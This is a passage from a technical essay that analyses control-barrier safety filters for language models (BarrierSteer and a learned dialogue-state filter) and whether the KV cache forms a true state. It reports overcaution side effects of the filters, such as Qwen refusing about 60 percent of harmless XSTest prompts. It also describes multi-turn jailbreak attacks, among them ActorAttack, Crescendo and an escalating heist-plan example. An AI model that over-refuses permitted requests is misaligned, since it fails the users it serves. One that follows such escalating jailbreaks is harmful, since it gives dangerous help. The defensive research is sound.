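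The jumps are the main concern for a barrier filter, because it has to forecast each step. When a single changed token moves the vector far away, the previous vector does little to help the filter predict the move.

### How BarrierSteer learns what is safe

Tran and colleagues nevertheless build their filter, BarrierSteer, on the token-time hidden state. They use layer 20 in four chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their data comes from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing defences. They set aside 80 of its 400 behaviours for evaluation and apply nine known attack methods to the other 320. A classifier then labels each response as safe or unsafe.

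The labels apply to whole responses, but the filter has to score single vectors, so Tran and colleagues give every token's vector the label of its response. This yields about 2.75 million labelled vectors per model. It also means that the opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe even when they could equally have begun a harmless one. They defend this by arguing that a token's vector also carries information about the prompt and the text so far. On a charitable reading, the copied label makes the score a forecast of how the response will end if the filter does not intervene.

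Four small neural networks $b_1, \dots, b_4$ learn from these vectors. Training pushes all four scores up to zero or above on safe vectors, and pushes at least one score below zero on unsafe vectors. Nothing in this objective concerns how one vector leads to the next. The four scores then go into a smooth version of the minimum:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{4} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}.$$

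The value of $B$ never exceeds the smallest $b_k$, so $B(h) \ge 0$ ensures that all four scores are non-negative. The HarmBench experiments use $\kappa = 100$, which keeps $B$ very close to the minimum.

### The correction at each token

As its rule for how the state moves, BarrierSteer uses $\dot h = u$, which means that the vector moves exactly as the controller directs. The motion without steering is the difference between the last two vectors, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, with one token as the unit of time. If all scores at $h_t$ are non-negative, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it solves a quadratic program:

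$$\min_u \ \|u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(h_t)^\top u + \alpha B(h_t) \ge 0,$$

and replaces $h_t$ with $h'_t = h_{t-1} + u$. Here $\nabla B$ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. With one combined barrier, the solution is a short formula:

$$h'_t = h_t + \lambda\,\nabla B(h_t), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; -\nabla B(h_t)^\top(h_t - h_{t-1}) - \alpha B(h_t)\big)}{\|\nabla B(h_t)\|^2}.$$

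Because it uses this formula, the method takes only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with about 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that searches for its correction numerically.

In a one-dimensional example of the rule, let the barrier be $b(h) = h$, so that non-negative values are safe, and let $\alpha = 0.01$. In all three cases below, the new value is $-1$, and the constraint requires $u \ge 0.01$.

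| Previous value $h_{t-1}$ | New value $h_t$ | Motion without steering | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.01 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.99 |
| −3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

In the top row, the correction slightly more than cancels the fall. The textbook condition tests the barrier at the starting point, $h_{t-1}$, and would have allowed a fall to 0.99. In the middle row, the vector barely moves and remains unsafe. In the bottom row, the filter changes nothing, because the value has been rising and already satisfies the constraint.

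The same unsafe vector thus receives a large correction, a tiny one or none, depending on the previous token's vector. That token is usually a different word, so the difference between their vectors isn't a velocity in the ordinary sense. Jaca and colleagues found that the first layer's output vectors look almost random from one token to the next, although those in deeper layers stay similar for stretches of text.

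### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in the BarrierSteer paper states that the learned safe set is "locally forward invariant", and that a vector outside the set moves towards it at an exponential rate. It assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the one-step motion of the hidden state is locally Lipschitz and well approximated by $\dot h = u$. The proof is then short. The quadratic program enforces its constraint, and under $\dot h = u$ the score changes at the rate $\nabla B^\top u$, so

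$$\dot B \ge -\alpha B \quad\Rightarrow\quad B(h') \ge e^{-\alpha} B(h).$$

A non-negative score stays non-negative, and a violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size, a reduction of at least about 1 percent for $\alpha = 0.01$. The bottom row of the table does not fit this result, since the violation at $h_t$ stays at 1 when it should fall to 0.99. The proof assumes the motion starts from the vector where the filter tested the barrier, but the algorithm starts from the vector before it.

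Tran and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the method gives no worst-case guarantee and that an edited vector may still lie outside the safe set after one update. They defend $\dot h = u$ as a local model of one step, which the filter re-estimates at every token, and do not claim that it describes decoding over a whole answer.

This defence has some merit. Feedback compensates for many faults in a model, and the filter corrects each vector before the decoder samples the next token. If we apply the rule to the toy text $(0, 1)$ followed by 0, with the barrier $b(h) = h - 0.5$, nothing at $h_2 = 1.5$ indicates that the value will fall to 1/3. Once it does, the filter raises it to about 1.502 before the decoder samples again.

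However, the model of how the state changes contributes little to this success. LiSeCo's formula doesn't need such a model, and in the middle row of the table it would have reached the boundary of the safe set in one edit, whereas BarrierSteer stops at $-0.99$.

Recomputing also doesn't fix how the model treats the next token. Under $\dot h = u$, the next step begins at the edited vector, so corrections accumulate from token to token. In a transformer, an edit after layer 20 changes the keys and values only in layers 21 and above, while the next token's layer-20 vector depends on those in layers 1 to 20. The edit can therefore influence $h_{t+1}$ only by changing which token the decoder samples. If the sampled token doesn't change, neither does $h_{t+1}$, and any violation there appears at full size. Repeated corrections of 1 percent would halve a violation in about 69 tokens in the model,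 but in the network the correction at layer 20 has to start again with each token.

The filter also doesn't use the barrier's early warning. It acts only when a score is negative, after the limit has been crossed, so a margin can fall from 10 to 0.1 in one token without a response.

### Results against attacks

Tran and colleagues test *static* and *adaptive* attacks. The static attacks apply the same nine methods as the training data to the 80 reserved behaviours. The adaptive attack, which does not appear in the training data, searches for prompts that work while the filter is running. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

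| Model | Static, no defence | Static, $\alpha=0.01$ | Static, $\alpha=0.1$ | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, $\alpha=0.01$ | Adaptive, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 70 | 73.0 ± 1.1 | 53.0 ± 23.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 8.6 ± 14.9 | 0.8 ± 1.9 | 74 | 61.3 ± 11.0 | 19.6 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 ± 1.9 | 1.3 ± 2.2 | 72 | 18.7 ± 14.5 | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
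| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 62 | 24.8 ± 1.8 | 12.7 ± 13.6 |

The paper gives $\alpha = 0.01$ as the setting for its main comparison with other defences, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match its detailed results for $\alpha = 0.1$. Only Qwen's match those for 0.01. The two settings give very different results against adaptive attacks. On Gemma, the filter gives no protection against these attacks at 0.01, and at 0.1 the protection varies widely between runs.

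Static attacks, by contrast, almost never succeed on most models, and earlier steering methods trained on the same data do worse. The side effects depend on the model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, Gemma's scores on general knowledge and math hardly change, but Qwen refuses about 60 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 28 percent without the filter. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, falls from 24.9 to 13.0 percent.

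Two further comparisons show that a flexible barrier and an edit that follows its gradient both help. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the learned barrier only as an alarm that triggers a fixed edit. Static attacks then succeeded 18.2 or 12.5 percent of the time, depending on the edit, compared with zero for the full method. On Qwen, they kept the update rule but replaced the neural barriers with linear ones, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percent. Neither comparison isolates the assumption $\dot h = u$, because the linear version keeps it and the alarm version removes both the assumption and the gradient. The success against static attacks is good evidence for the learned classifier, but it doesn't establish that $h_t$ is a state.

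### Learning a state for a whole dialogue

If the available vector isn't a state, a designer can try to learn one. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) do this in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* for conversations in which a user gradually approaches a harmful request. Each time step is a whole turn, made up of a question and its answer. In one of their examples, a user first asks about the appeal of heist films, then about how the characters plan and escape, and finally for a plan.

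Hu and colleagues convert each question and each answer into a vector of 768 numbers with a ready-made sentence-embedding model. They reject the answer's vector as a state, because the language model also remembers earlier turns. Instead they train two small networks, $f$ and $g$, such that

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad z_k \approx g(x_k, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0,$$

where $u_k$ is the vector of the user's $k$-th question and $z_k$ is the vector of the answer. The state $x_k$ also has 768 numbers. Nobody specifies what they mean. Training adjusts both networks so that $g$ predicts the answers well, which rewards $f$ for keeping whatever in the earlier questions helps with the prediction.

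$x_k$ is a state of the learned model by construction, but it is only a questionable approximation of the real conversation's state, because the answers never enter $f$. Suppose a user asks for a set of instructions and then writes "explain step two in more detail". The second request may be dangerous if the model supplied the instructions and pointless if it refused, yet the learned state is the same in both cases. Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that, for fixed questions and a fixed temperature, states and answer vectors should not depend on the random seed. A designer could relax this assumption by also feeding the actual answer into $f$.

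Safety enters through a predictor $s(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, which judges a question before the language model answers it. GPT-4o rated the training answers from 1 to 5, and only 5 counts as a successful attack. The predictor estimates the probability of each rating and returns the probability of a 5 minus that of the most likely safe rating. A negative value therefore means safe, the reverse of the sign convention used so far. The barrier takes the worst case over a set $U_{k-1}$ of questions that could plausibly come next:

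$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} s(x, u) + \eta,$$

where $\eta \ge 0$ is a margin. The theorem requires two conditions at every turn:

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1}) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} \phi_{k+1}\big(f(x_{k-1}, u)\big) < 0.$$

This means that no plausible question can draw out a harmful answer now or lead to a state where the next question could. The condition uses a transition function to predict the next state, which BarrierSteer's rule never does. However, the proof assumes that the predictor's output is the true rating, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the predictor and the learned state are.

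In use, the filter computes $s$ only for the question the user actually asked, without searching through the other plausible questions, and blocks the question if $s + \eta \ge 0$. Hu and colleagues connect this shortcut to the theorem by assuming that the actual questions in the current and next turns are the worst ones available. A determined attacker might come close to meeting this assumption, but it fails for an ordinary user, whose harmless question passing the filter is no evidence that every other plausible question would have been harmless.

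The training data consist of 5,327 conversations between automated attackers and GPT-3.5-turbo, of which 2,254 ended in a successful attack. One term in the training objective applies $f$ to compute the next state and penalises an unsafe verdict on the following question, except near the end of a conversation. Adding this term lowered the success rate of all three test attacks on both models in the comparison. The success rate of ActorAttack, for example, fell from 38.5 to 13.5 percent on GPT-3.5-turbo and from 24.5 to 12 percent on Llama-3-8B. Because the penalised quantity is the next turn's ordinary score, the term may work mainly by teaching the predictor to treat early turns as safe, rather than by looking ahead.

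The filter needs only the user's questions, so Hu and colleagues could place the same trained networks in front of other companies' models, including two from late 2025. The table gives percentages without and with the filter.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 60.0 → 3.5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 54.0 → 11.0 |
| Crescendo succeeds | 56.5 → 26.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 |
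| Opposite-day succeeds | 72.5 → 32.5 | 32.5 → 10.5 | 25.0 → 13.5 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 0.4 → 2.6 | 5.2 → 12.2 | 3.5 → 7.4 |

Every attack became less successful on every model, although Crescendo, which escalates its requests step by step, still succeeded in 30 percent of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filter also gave some protection against attacks it had not seen in training, reducing success rates on Llama-3-8B from 42.5 to 17.5 percent for ActorAttack and from 40.5 to 15 percent for Opposite-day.

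The filter is very sensitive to its margin. With $\eta = 0.001$, the setting used for the GPT-4o results above, the model's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU falls from 87.0 to 62.7 percent, because a question that the filter blocks counts as wrong. With $\eta = 0$, the accuracy is 85.1 percent, but Crescendo succeeds 48.5 percent of the time. In the heist conversation, the turn that asked for the plan scored 0.0002, and two earlier turns with acceptable answers scored −0.0010 and −0.0011. This suggests that small changes in the margin matter because the estimated probabilities that separate safe turns from unsafe ones can differ by only about a thousandth.

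## Is the key-value cache the true state or a redundant copy?

The dialogue filter had to learn a state from data because its only inputs were questions and answers. A designer with access to the model's internals already has a better candidate in the key-value cache, which holds the information missing from the newest token's vector.

The key-value cache can be both a true state and redundant, because one state can be a copy of another. Pakniyat (2026) proves that the cache is an exact internal state, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "entirely redundant". The cache, the token string and the full grid of residual vectors all predict the same future until someone edits activations or deletes cache entries.

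### Why the cache is a state

Let $X_n$ be the keys and values in every layer for the first $n$ tokens $s$, and let $w$ be the next token. Pakniyat's proof has three steps.

First, the vectors of earlier tokens stay the same when $w$ arrives. The new token adds one row to the matrix of embeddings and leaves the other rows alone. Only attention could carry information from $w$ back to an earlier position, and the causal mask rules this out by setting those scores to $-\infty$, so that their weights are zero. If the first $n$ rows are unchanged when they enter a layer, they are therefore unchanged when they leave it, and by induction this holds for every layer:

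$$h_j^{(l)}(s \text{ followed by } w) = h_j^{(l)}(s) \quad \text{for all } j \le n.$$

Second, the model can compute the new column of the grid from $X_n$ and $w$ alone. It starts from the embedding of $w$ at position $n+1$, and all that each layer needs from the earlier positions is their cached keys and values. The cache then grows by the new keys and values, and the old entries stay as they were:

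$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w).$$

Third, the top of the new column gives the logits, so these also depend only on the cache and the incoming token:

$$z = \eta(X_n, w).$$

If two histories produce the same cache, the model responds identically to any tokens that follow. In the one-number model from the previous section, the texts $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ produced the same hidden value of 1.5 but different caches, which is why the same next token led to different results.

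The proof treats $w$ as an input from outside. When the model generates text by itself, the pending token has to be part of the state. Suppose the model has processed "The cat sat" and the decoder samples "on" in one run and "under" in another. The two caches are identical until the model processes the new token, but the texts will continue differently. The state of a self-running generator is therefore the pair $(X_n, w)$, and one step is

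$$(X_n, w) \;\to\; \big(\varphi(X_n, w),\, w'\big), \qquad w' \sim \text{softmax}\big(\eta(X_n, w)/\tau\big).$$

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs the cache with the newest token's final hidden vector. This pair describes the state just before sampling, when the vector determines the next token's probabilities.

### Recomputing the cache from residual vectors

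The redundancy argument starts from how a layer produces its keys and values. In the models that Qasim and colleagues study,

$$k_p^{(l)} = R_p\, W_K^{(l)}\, \text{norm}\big(h_p^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad v_p^{(l)} = W_V^{(l)}\, \text{norm}\big(h_p^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed weights, and the rotation $R_p$, a common replacement for GPT-2's position vectors, depends only on the token's position. Anyone who has the residual vectors can therefore compute the cache.

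Qasim and colleagues used six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, to test whether the cache is redundant. In the five models with ordinary attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones exactly. Recomputation also did not change these models' accuracy on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, or their prediction quality on Wikipedia text. With greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it, but generation was 1.7 to 3.8 times faster with the cache.

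The exception was Gemma 3-4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, each token attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Recomputed values still matched in these layers, but keys did not. Qasim and colleagues attribute this to the rotation of the keys, which in these layers depends on a token's place in the window. Recomputation that ignored the window reduced Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy from 49.2 to 25.0 percent, about the level of guessing. But Gemma passed the 30-token test, in which the model reprocessed the whole text at every step. This suggests that recomputation failed because it lacked details about positions and windows, not because the residual vectors lacked information about the text.

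### One layer of residual vectors is not enough

Qasim and colleagues go further and claim that the residual vectors of all positions at any single layer form a complete state. To test this, they ran a small model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". At a chosen layer, they replaced the residual vectors from the France question with those from the Australia question and let the model continue. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as for the Australia question. They got the same result at all 30 layers, and at all 24 layers of a second model.

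The test's result was almost guaranteed, since the remaining layers repeat the same computation on the same numbers. It confirms that one row of the grid determines the next token's probabilities. But a state in token time must also determine what happens after that token, and the claim fails because one row does not.

To see why, extend the one-number model with a small MLP. Attention adds the average of the embeddings so far, and the MLP then turns the result into its absolute value:

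$$h_t = \left|\, e_t + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\le t} e_j \,\right|.$$

Take two texts that consist of a single token, one with embedding 1 and the other with embedding −1. The first gives $|1+1| = 2$ and the second gives $|-1-1| = 2$, so the row above the layer is the same for both. Now add a token with embedding 1 to each:

| Text | Row after the layer | New entry after the token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | 2 | $\lvert 1 + 1 \rvert = 2$ |
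| (−1) | 2 | $\lvert 1 + 0 \rvert = 1$ |

The new token attends to keys and values that come from *below* the layer, where the two texts still differ. In a full transformer, the row after layer 8 is enough to recompute the keys and values of layers 9 and above. But the next token has to climb through layers 1 to 8 first, and for that it needs the lower rows. (In practice, different texts almost always leave different rows, so one could look up the text behind a row and rerun the model, with the same drawbacks as looking up a single vector.)

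A set of residual vectors that includes every row a layer reads is therefore a state, without any such lookup. The bottom row is also enough by itself, because the model can rebuild the others from it. But that row contains only token embeddings and positions, so storing it amounts to storing the text.

### What the small checkpoints would have to contain

This matters for the paper's most striking number. Gemma 3-4B has 34 layers, and each stores keys and values for 4 heads of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

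$$2 \cdot 34 \cdot 4 \cdot 256 \cdot 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, or 136 KB. One residual vector has 2,560 numbers and takes 5 KB. Qasim and colleagues propose a method called KV-Direct, which deletes old cache entries, keeps a residual vector as a checkpoint and recomputes the keys and values when a later token needs them. They say that one vector per token serves all layers, which would save 96 percent of the memory.

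The algorithm as described, however, stores a residual vector for each layer and reads it back at the same layer, as the formulas for $k$ and $v$ require. For Gemma this takes $34 \cdot 5$ KB, or 170 KB per token, which is more than the cache it replaces. A single 5 KB vector is enough only if it is the embedding, but then the model has to rerun all its layers to rebuild the cache, and it could do that from the token ID, which takes only a few bytes.

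The paper also states that its prototype recomputes everything and keeps no recent entries in the cache. Rerunning the model on the text should give the same output as ordinary decoding, so the prototype's perfect match doesn't show that 5 KB checkpoints work at every layer. The paper compares the prototype with five methods that delete cache entries, which reproduced only 5 to 28 percent of the original tokens. This comparison has the same limitation, because it is between deletion and complete recomputation.

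### The same state in three sizes

For an unedited model, the choice among the three descriptions depends on storage and computing time. The table gives each description's size per token, assuming two bytes per number.

| | GPT-2-small | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 2 bytes | at most 4 bytes |
| Residual vectors that the layers read | 18 KB | 170 KB |
| Keys and values | 36 KB | 136 KB |

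The cache is twice the size of the residual grid in GPT-2-small but smaller than the grid in Gemma, because Gemma's eight query heads share four sets of keys and values.

The text is by far the smallest description and the slowest to use. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives an example in which 128,000 tokens fill a 41.9 GB cache, although their token IDs would fit in about half a megabyte. Fetching that cache from elsewhere is still 38 to 2,100 times faster than recomputing it from the text. Qasim and colleagues found recomputation faster than reading from memory, taking as little as a fifth of the time for the entries of 500 tokens, but they timed only the last step, from stored residual vectors to keys and values, and not the work of producing those vectors.

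The equivalence is also exact only in ideal arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the rounding error depends on the order of additions, which can differ between cached and uncached runs. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared such runs on school math problems, using three models in a 16-bit format. The two runs produced different texts in all 31,500 pairs, even with greedy decoding. In a smaller test with 32-bit numbers, no tokens differed. The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's two measurements of how far the 16-bit probabilities diverge differ by a factor of about 100, and Qasim and colleagues saw no difference over 30 tokens in a similar format.

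The claim that rounding can change a text at all is less controversial. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that greedy outputs also differ between two 16-bit formats. Redoing only the final multiplication in 32-bit precision made the outputs match for 22 of the 30 prompts on which the paper tried this correction. Strictly speaking, then, the numbers in memory are the state of the running program, and the text determines them only up to rounding. To replay a run exactly, an engineer has to save the cache or repeat the same operations in the same order.

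### The cache is not minimal

Pakniyat calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of past inputs, but proves only that it is sufficient. The cache would be minimal if any two different caches led to different behavior for at least one future input.

The one-number model without the MLP, which ignores the order of past tokens, shows that a cache can fail this test. After the text $(3, 0)$ the cache holds the values 3 and 0, and after $(0, 3)$ it holds 0 and 3. If the pending token has embedding $e$ in both cases, both texts give

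$$h_3 = e + \frac{3 + 0 + e}{3}.$$

The same holds for every later token, because this model's outputs depend on its history only through the sum and number of past embeddings. The cache grows with every token and also records the order of past tokens, which no longer affects the output.

A trained transformer encodes token positions and weights tokens unequally in attention, so swapping two tokens usually changes its future outputs. But its cache can contain useless entries. In Gemma's sliding-window layers, the keys and values of a token that has left the window cannot affect any later computation, although they influenced other entries earlier.

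Oomerjee and colleagues give a more general reason to expect surplus information. The cache after 100 tokens contains the cache after every smaller number of tokens. It therefore keeps whatever the model needed for earlier predictions, even if that information has no further use. They also prove that the cache and the final hidden vector form the deepest "bottleneck" between past and future text. Their theorem compares only variables that the network computes, so a shorter summary, such as the sum and count in the toy model, may still exist.

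Because of this surplus, a learned safety score could rate the cache of $(3, 0)$ safe and that of $(0, 3)$ unsafe, although the model will behave identically from then on in both cases. Nothing in the cache marks such differences as irrelevant, so the score has to be trained to ignore them.

### A finite chain of contexts

The token string has a different advantage, which is that there are only finitely many strings of limited length. If the model keeps only the last $T$ tokens, its state is one of

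$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^T$$

possible contexts, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For GPT-2-small this is about $10^{4814}$. Pakniyat shows that generation is then a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. From context $s$, the chain moves with probability $P(w \mid s)$ to the context that results from appending $w$ and cutting the text to length. The probabilities don't change over time because the weights are fixed. Since the number of contexts is finite, the chain also has at least one *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities for the contexts that one more step leaves unchanged.

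Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so each context has exactly one successor. A path through finitely many contexts has to return to one of them eventually, and from there it repeats forever. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, a limit of two tokens and the following greedy choices:

| Context | Next token | New context |
|---|---|---|
| ab | b | bb |
| bb | a | ba |
| ba | a | aa |
| aa | b | ab |

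The model writes "abbaabba…" and returns to the same context every four steps.

According to Pakniyat, this result explains why greedy decoding often gets stuck in repetitive loops. The result proves that some cycle must occur if the model keeps generating and nobody adds text. However, its upper limit on the cycle's length is the number of contexts, and no computer will ever generate $10^{4814}$ tokens. The loops people observe repeat after a few words or sentences, and the result doesn't explain why they are so short.

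### Edits that the text does not record

Once someone edits activations by hand, the token string no longer determines the model's next-token probabilities, so it is no longer a state. Suppose two copies of GPT-2-small process "The cat sat", and an engineer adds a vector to the residual stream at "sat" after layer 8 in one of them. The keys and values for "sat" in layers 9 to 12 then differ between the copies. If both sample "on", their texts are still identical, but when they process "on", they attend to different keys and values and may assign different probabilities to the next token. The cache and the pending token together still determine those probabilities, so they remain a state.

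If a server discards the cache to save memory and later rebuilds it from the text, the effect of the edit is lost. A filter that applies a fixed rule from the first token onwards is an exception, because replaying the text with the filter on reproduces its edits.

The residual grid can still serve as the state after an activation edit if someone records the edited vectors. If someone changes keys or values directly, the grid is no longer enough, because no residual vector corresponds to the new entries.

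### Deleting a token's entries does not delete its influence

The cache grows with the length of the text, so many systems limit its size by deleting entries, which is called *eviction*. According to *MomentKV* (2026), the usual eviction methods differ in how they choose what to delete, but all of them then distribute the attention weights among the remaining entries as if the deleted ones had never existed. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) describes eviction as turning the growing cache into a memory with a fixed number of slots, where a token that loses its slot never gets it back.

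It is tempting to think of this as cutting the text short, as in the finite Markov chain above. A version of the one-number model with two identical layers shows the difference. Start with the text $(3, 0)$, remove the 3 and then process another token with embedding 0:

| | Layer 1 entries | Layer 2 entries | Final value of the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 3, 0 | 6, 1.5 | 3.83 |
| Entries for the 3 deleted | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
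| Model rerun on the shortened text (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second token's entry in layer 2 is 1.5 because that token attended to the 3 in layer 1. Deleting the entries for the 3 leaves the 1.5 unchanged, so the deleted token still contributes 0.75 to the new value. In a real transformer, positions also differ, because Pakniyat's chain renumbers the remaining tokens from 1 when it cuts the text, while the surviving entries of an evicted cache still reflect their old positions.

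The same effect occurs in trained models. In tests for *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a system for reusing cached text segments, the experimenters put a family name in the prompt before the segment and kept only the segment's cache. The model could still occasionally reproduce the name, even though the segment did not contain it. They mention this only as a side observation, but because of it they exclude user-specific text whenever they generate a reusable cache.

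Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, study the problem directly. They want a model to forget a passage it has already processed, such as an outdated fact or a malicious instruction in an imported file. Deleting only the passage's own entries "can fail completely", because every later entry depends on it. Recomputing a few of the entries after the passage is also insufficient. The exact solution is to keep the entries from before the passage and rerun the model on everything after it. This becomes slow when a short passage has a long text behind it. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time for this recomputation increased by a factor of 17.6. (Li and colleagues propose a faster approximation that edits the cache, a kind of intervention that belongs to the section on reach.)

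*Memory as a cache* (2026) avoids the problem by encoding blocks of text separately. No block's entries depend on any other block, so deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never read it.

After some entries are evicted, the cache can still be a state, but of a modified system. That state must also include the position of the next token, which the number of entries no longer gives, and any scores the eviction rule uses to choose which entry to remove next. The complete original text is also sufficient if every eviction is replayed in order. The text of the surviving tokens is not sufficient, so a safety claim about that shortened text does not carry over to the running model.

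Compression can separate the cache from the text further. Some methods merge deleted entries into the remaining ones. *ResKV* (2026) points out that this changes keys and values that should have stayed exact, and the resulting cache may be one that no text would produce. Small approximation errors can also change the output substantially. When Qasim and colleagues halved the rank of the key and value projections, the projections kept more than 95 percent of their *spectral energy*, a standard measure of how much of a matrix an approximation preserves, but at most 15 percent of the generated tokens matched the original output.

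### A cache that the model rewrites

Oomerjee and colleagues argue that the surplus information in the cache may hinder a model's reasoning, and that periodically rewriting the cache could help the model keep what it needs for the next step. Their Bottlenecked Transformer adds a smaller network, the Cache Processor, to an existing language model to do this rewriting. The Cache Processor has one small transformer block for each layer of the main model.

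Whenever the model writes a line break, which marks the end of a reasoning step, the Cache Processor selects the entries from that step and 32 earlier entries that received the most attention from it. For each selected token, it joins the keys and values of a layer into one vector and maps it to 512 numbers. It processes these vectors together without a causal mask, so earlier tokens can take in information from later ones. The result is a correction for every selected key and value:

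$$k \leftarrow k + \sigma(g)\,\Delta_k, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \sigma(g)\,\Delta_v.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g$ is a learned number for each layer that controls the strength of the rewrite. It starts small so that an untrained processor can't ruin the cache.

The researchers first fine-tuned four language models on 128,000 math problems. They then froze these models and trained the Cache Processor to make the next reasoning step easier to predict. The table compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in percent, with and without the processor.

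| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 29.8 → 33.0 | 46.8 → 51.3 | 70.3 → 71.9 | 53.8 → 57.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 11.8 → 12.7 | 18.4 → 20.9 | 31.9 → 32.0 | 26.7 → 29.1 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 38.0 → 44.6 | 55.5 → 59.4 | 77.7 → 78.4 | 60.7 → 65.4 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 15.4 → 19.1 | 22.1 → 20.1 | 20.7 → 23.8 | 23.0 → 26.6 |
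| Gaokao-MathQA (Chinese exam questions) | 3.7 → 4.0 | 3.1 → 4.0 | 4.8 → 4.0 | 5.7 → 5.4 |

Most results improve, though the largest model gains little on the three math tests in the first rows. The processor received an extra round of training that the plain models did not. To control for this, Oomerjee and colleagues gave the plain Llama 3.2 1B model the same total number of rounds. The processor still did better in most comparisons on GSM8K, SVAMP, LogiQA and a harder version of GSM8K, but the plain model with additional fine-tuning usually did better on MATH and Gaokao-MathQA. They suggest that rewriting may make it harder for the model to access exact formulas from earlier in the text.

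Measurements on GSM8K show that the processor changes values noticeably but keys hardly at all, and that the changes are mostly in the earliest layers. Later tokens therefore attend to much the same positions but retrieve different information from them.

The first step of Pakniyat's proof fails for this model because earlier cache entries change after later tokens arrive. The cache is still the core of a state, but the transition rule now includes the rewriting. The state must also record where the current reasoning step began and how much its tokens have attended to earlier tokens, because the processor needs this information to choose which entries to rewrite, and the keys and values alone do not contain it.

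### States of fixed size

Oomerjee and colleagues contrast transformers with recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token. A recurrent network has to compress its past at every step, while a transformer can add entries to its cache. They cite research in which transformers do better at retrieving details from a text, and recurrent models often do better at applying rules systematically or to unfamiliar problems. Mamba, the transformer alternative from the first section, also has a fixed-size state. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, so one part of their state has a fixed size and the other grows with the text.

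Control theory usually assumes that the state has a fixed number of coordinates, but a transformer's cache changes length. A barrier function on the cache therefore has to accept inputs of varying length or use a summary that may no longer be a state.

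## What does forward invariance guarantee under each choice?

A set is forward invariant if the state never leaves it once inside. For the car, one set of positions and speeds was enough. In a transformer, each layer applies a different function and the cache grows with every token, so the form of the sets depends on which state variable is chosen.

### The condition for each candidate

In layer time, the designer needs a chain of sets $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_L$, one for each row of the grid, such that

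$$H^{(l-1)} \in C_{l-1} \ \Rightarrow\ H^{(l)} \in C_l, \qquad l = 1, \dots, L.$$

The last set, $C_L$, might contain the matrices for which the model gives insults a total probability below one in a million. Without a controller, the designer can easily build a chain by choosing $C_L$ and letting each earlier set contain exactly the matrices that the next layer maps into the following set. The guarantee then applies only if the prompt's embeddings lie in $C_0$, which the designer can check by running the model once. Even then, it covers only one set of next-token probabilities. Sampling a token adds a row to the matrix, and the designer has to show again that the new embeddings start in a suitable set.

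For the token-time hidden state, the layer is fixed, so one set $C$ of vectors serves at every step:

$$h_t \in C \ \Rightarrow\ h_{t+1} \in C.$$

Since $h_t$ is not a state, this implication can hold after one text and fail after another that produces the same vector. In practice, a designer can only claim that each new vector passes a test.

The cache and the token string need a family of sets, one for each length. If $S_n$ is the safe set for strings of $n$ tokens, the condition is

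$$s \in S_n \ \Rightarrow\ s \circ w \in S_{n+1} \quad \text{for every token } w \text{ that the decoder may sample},$$

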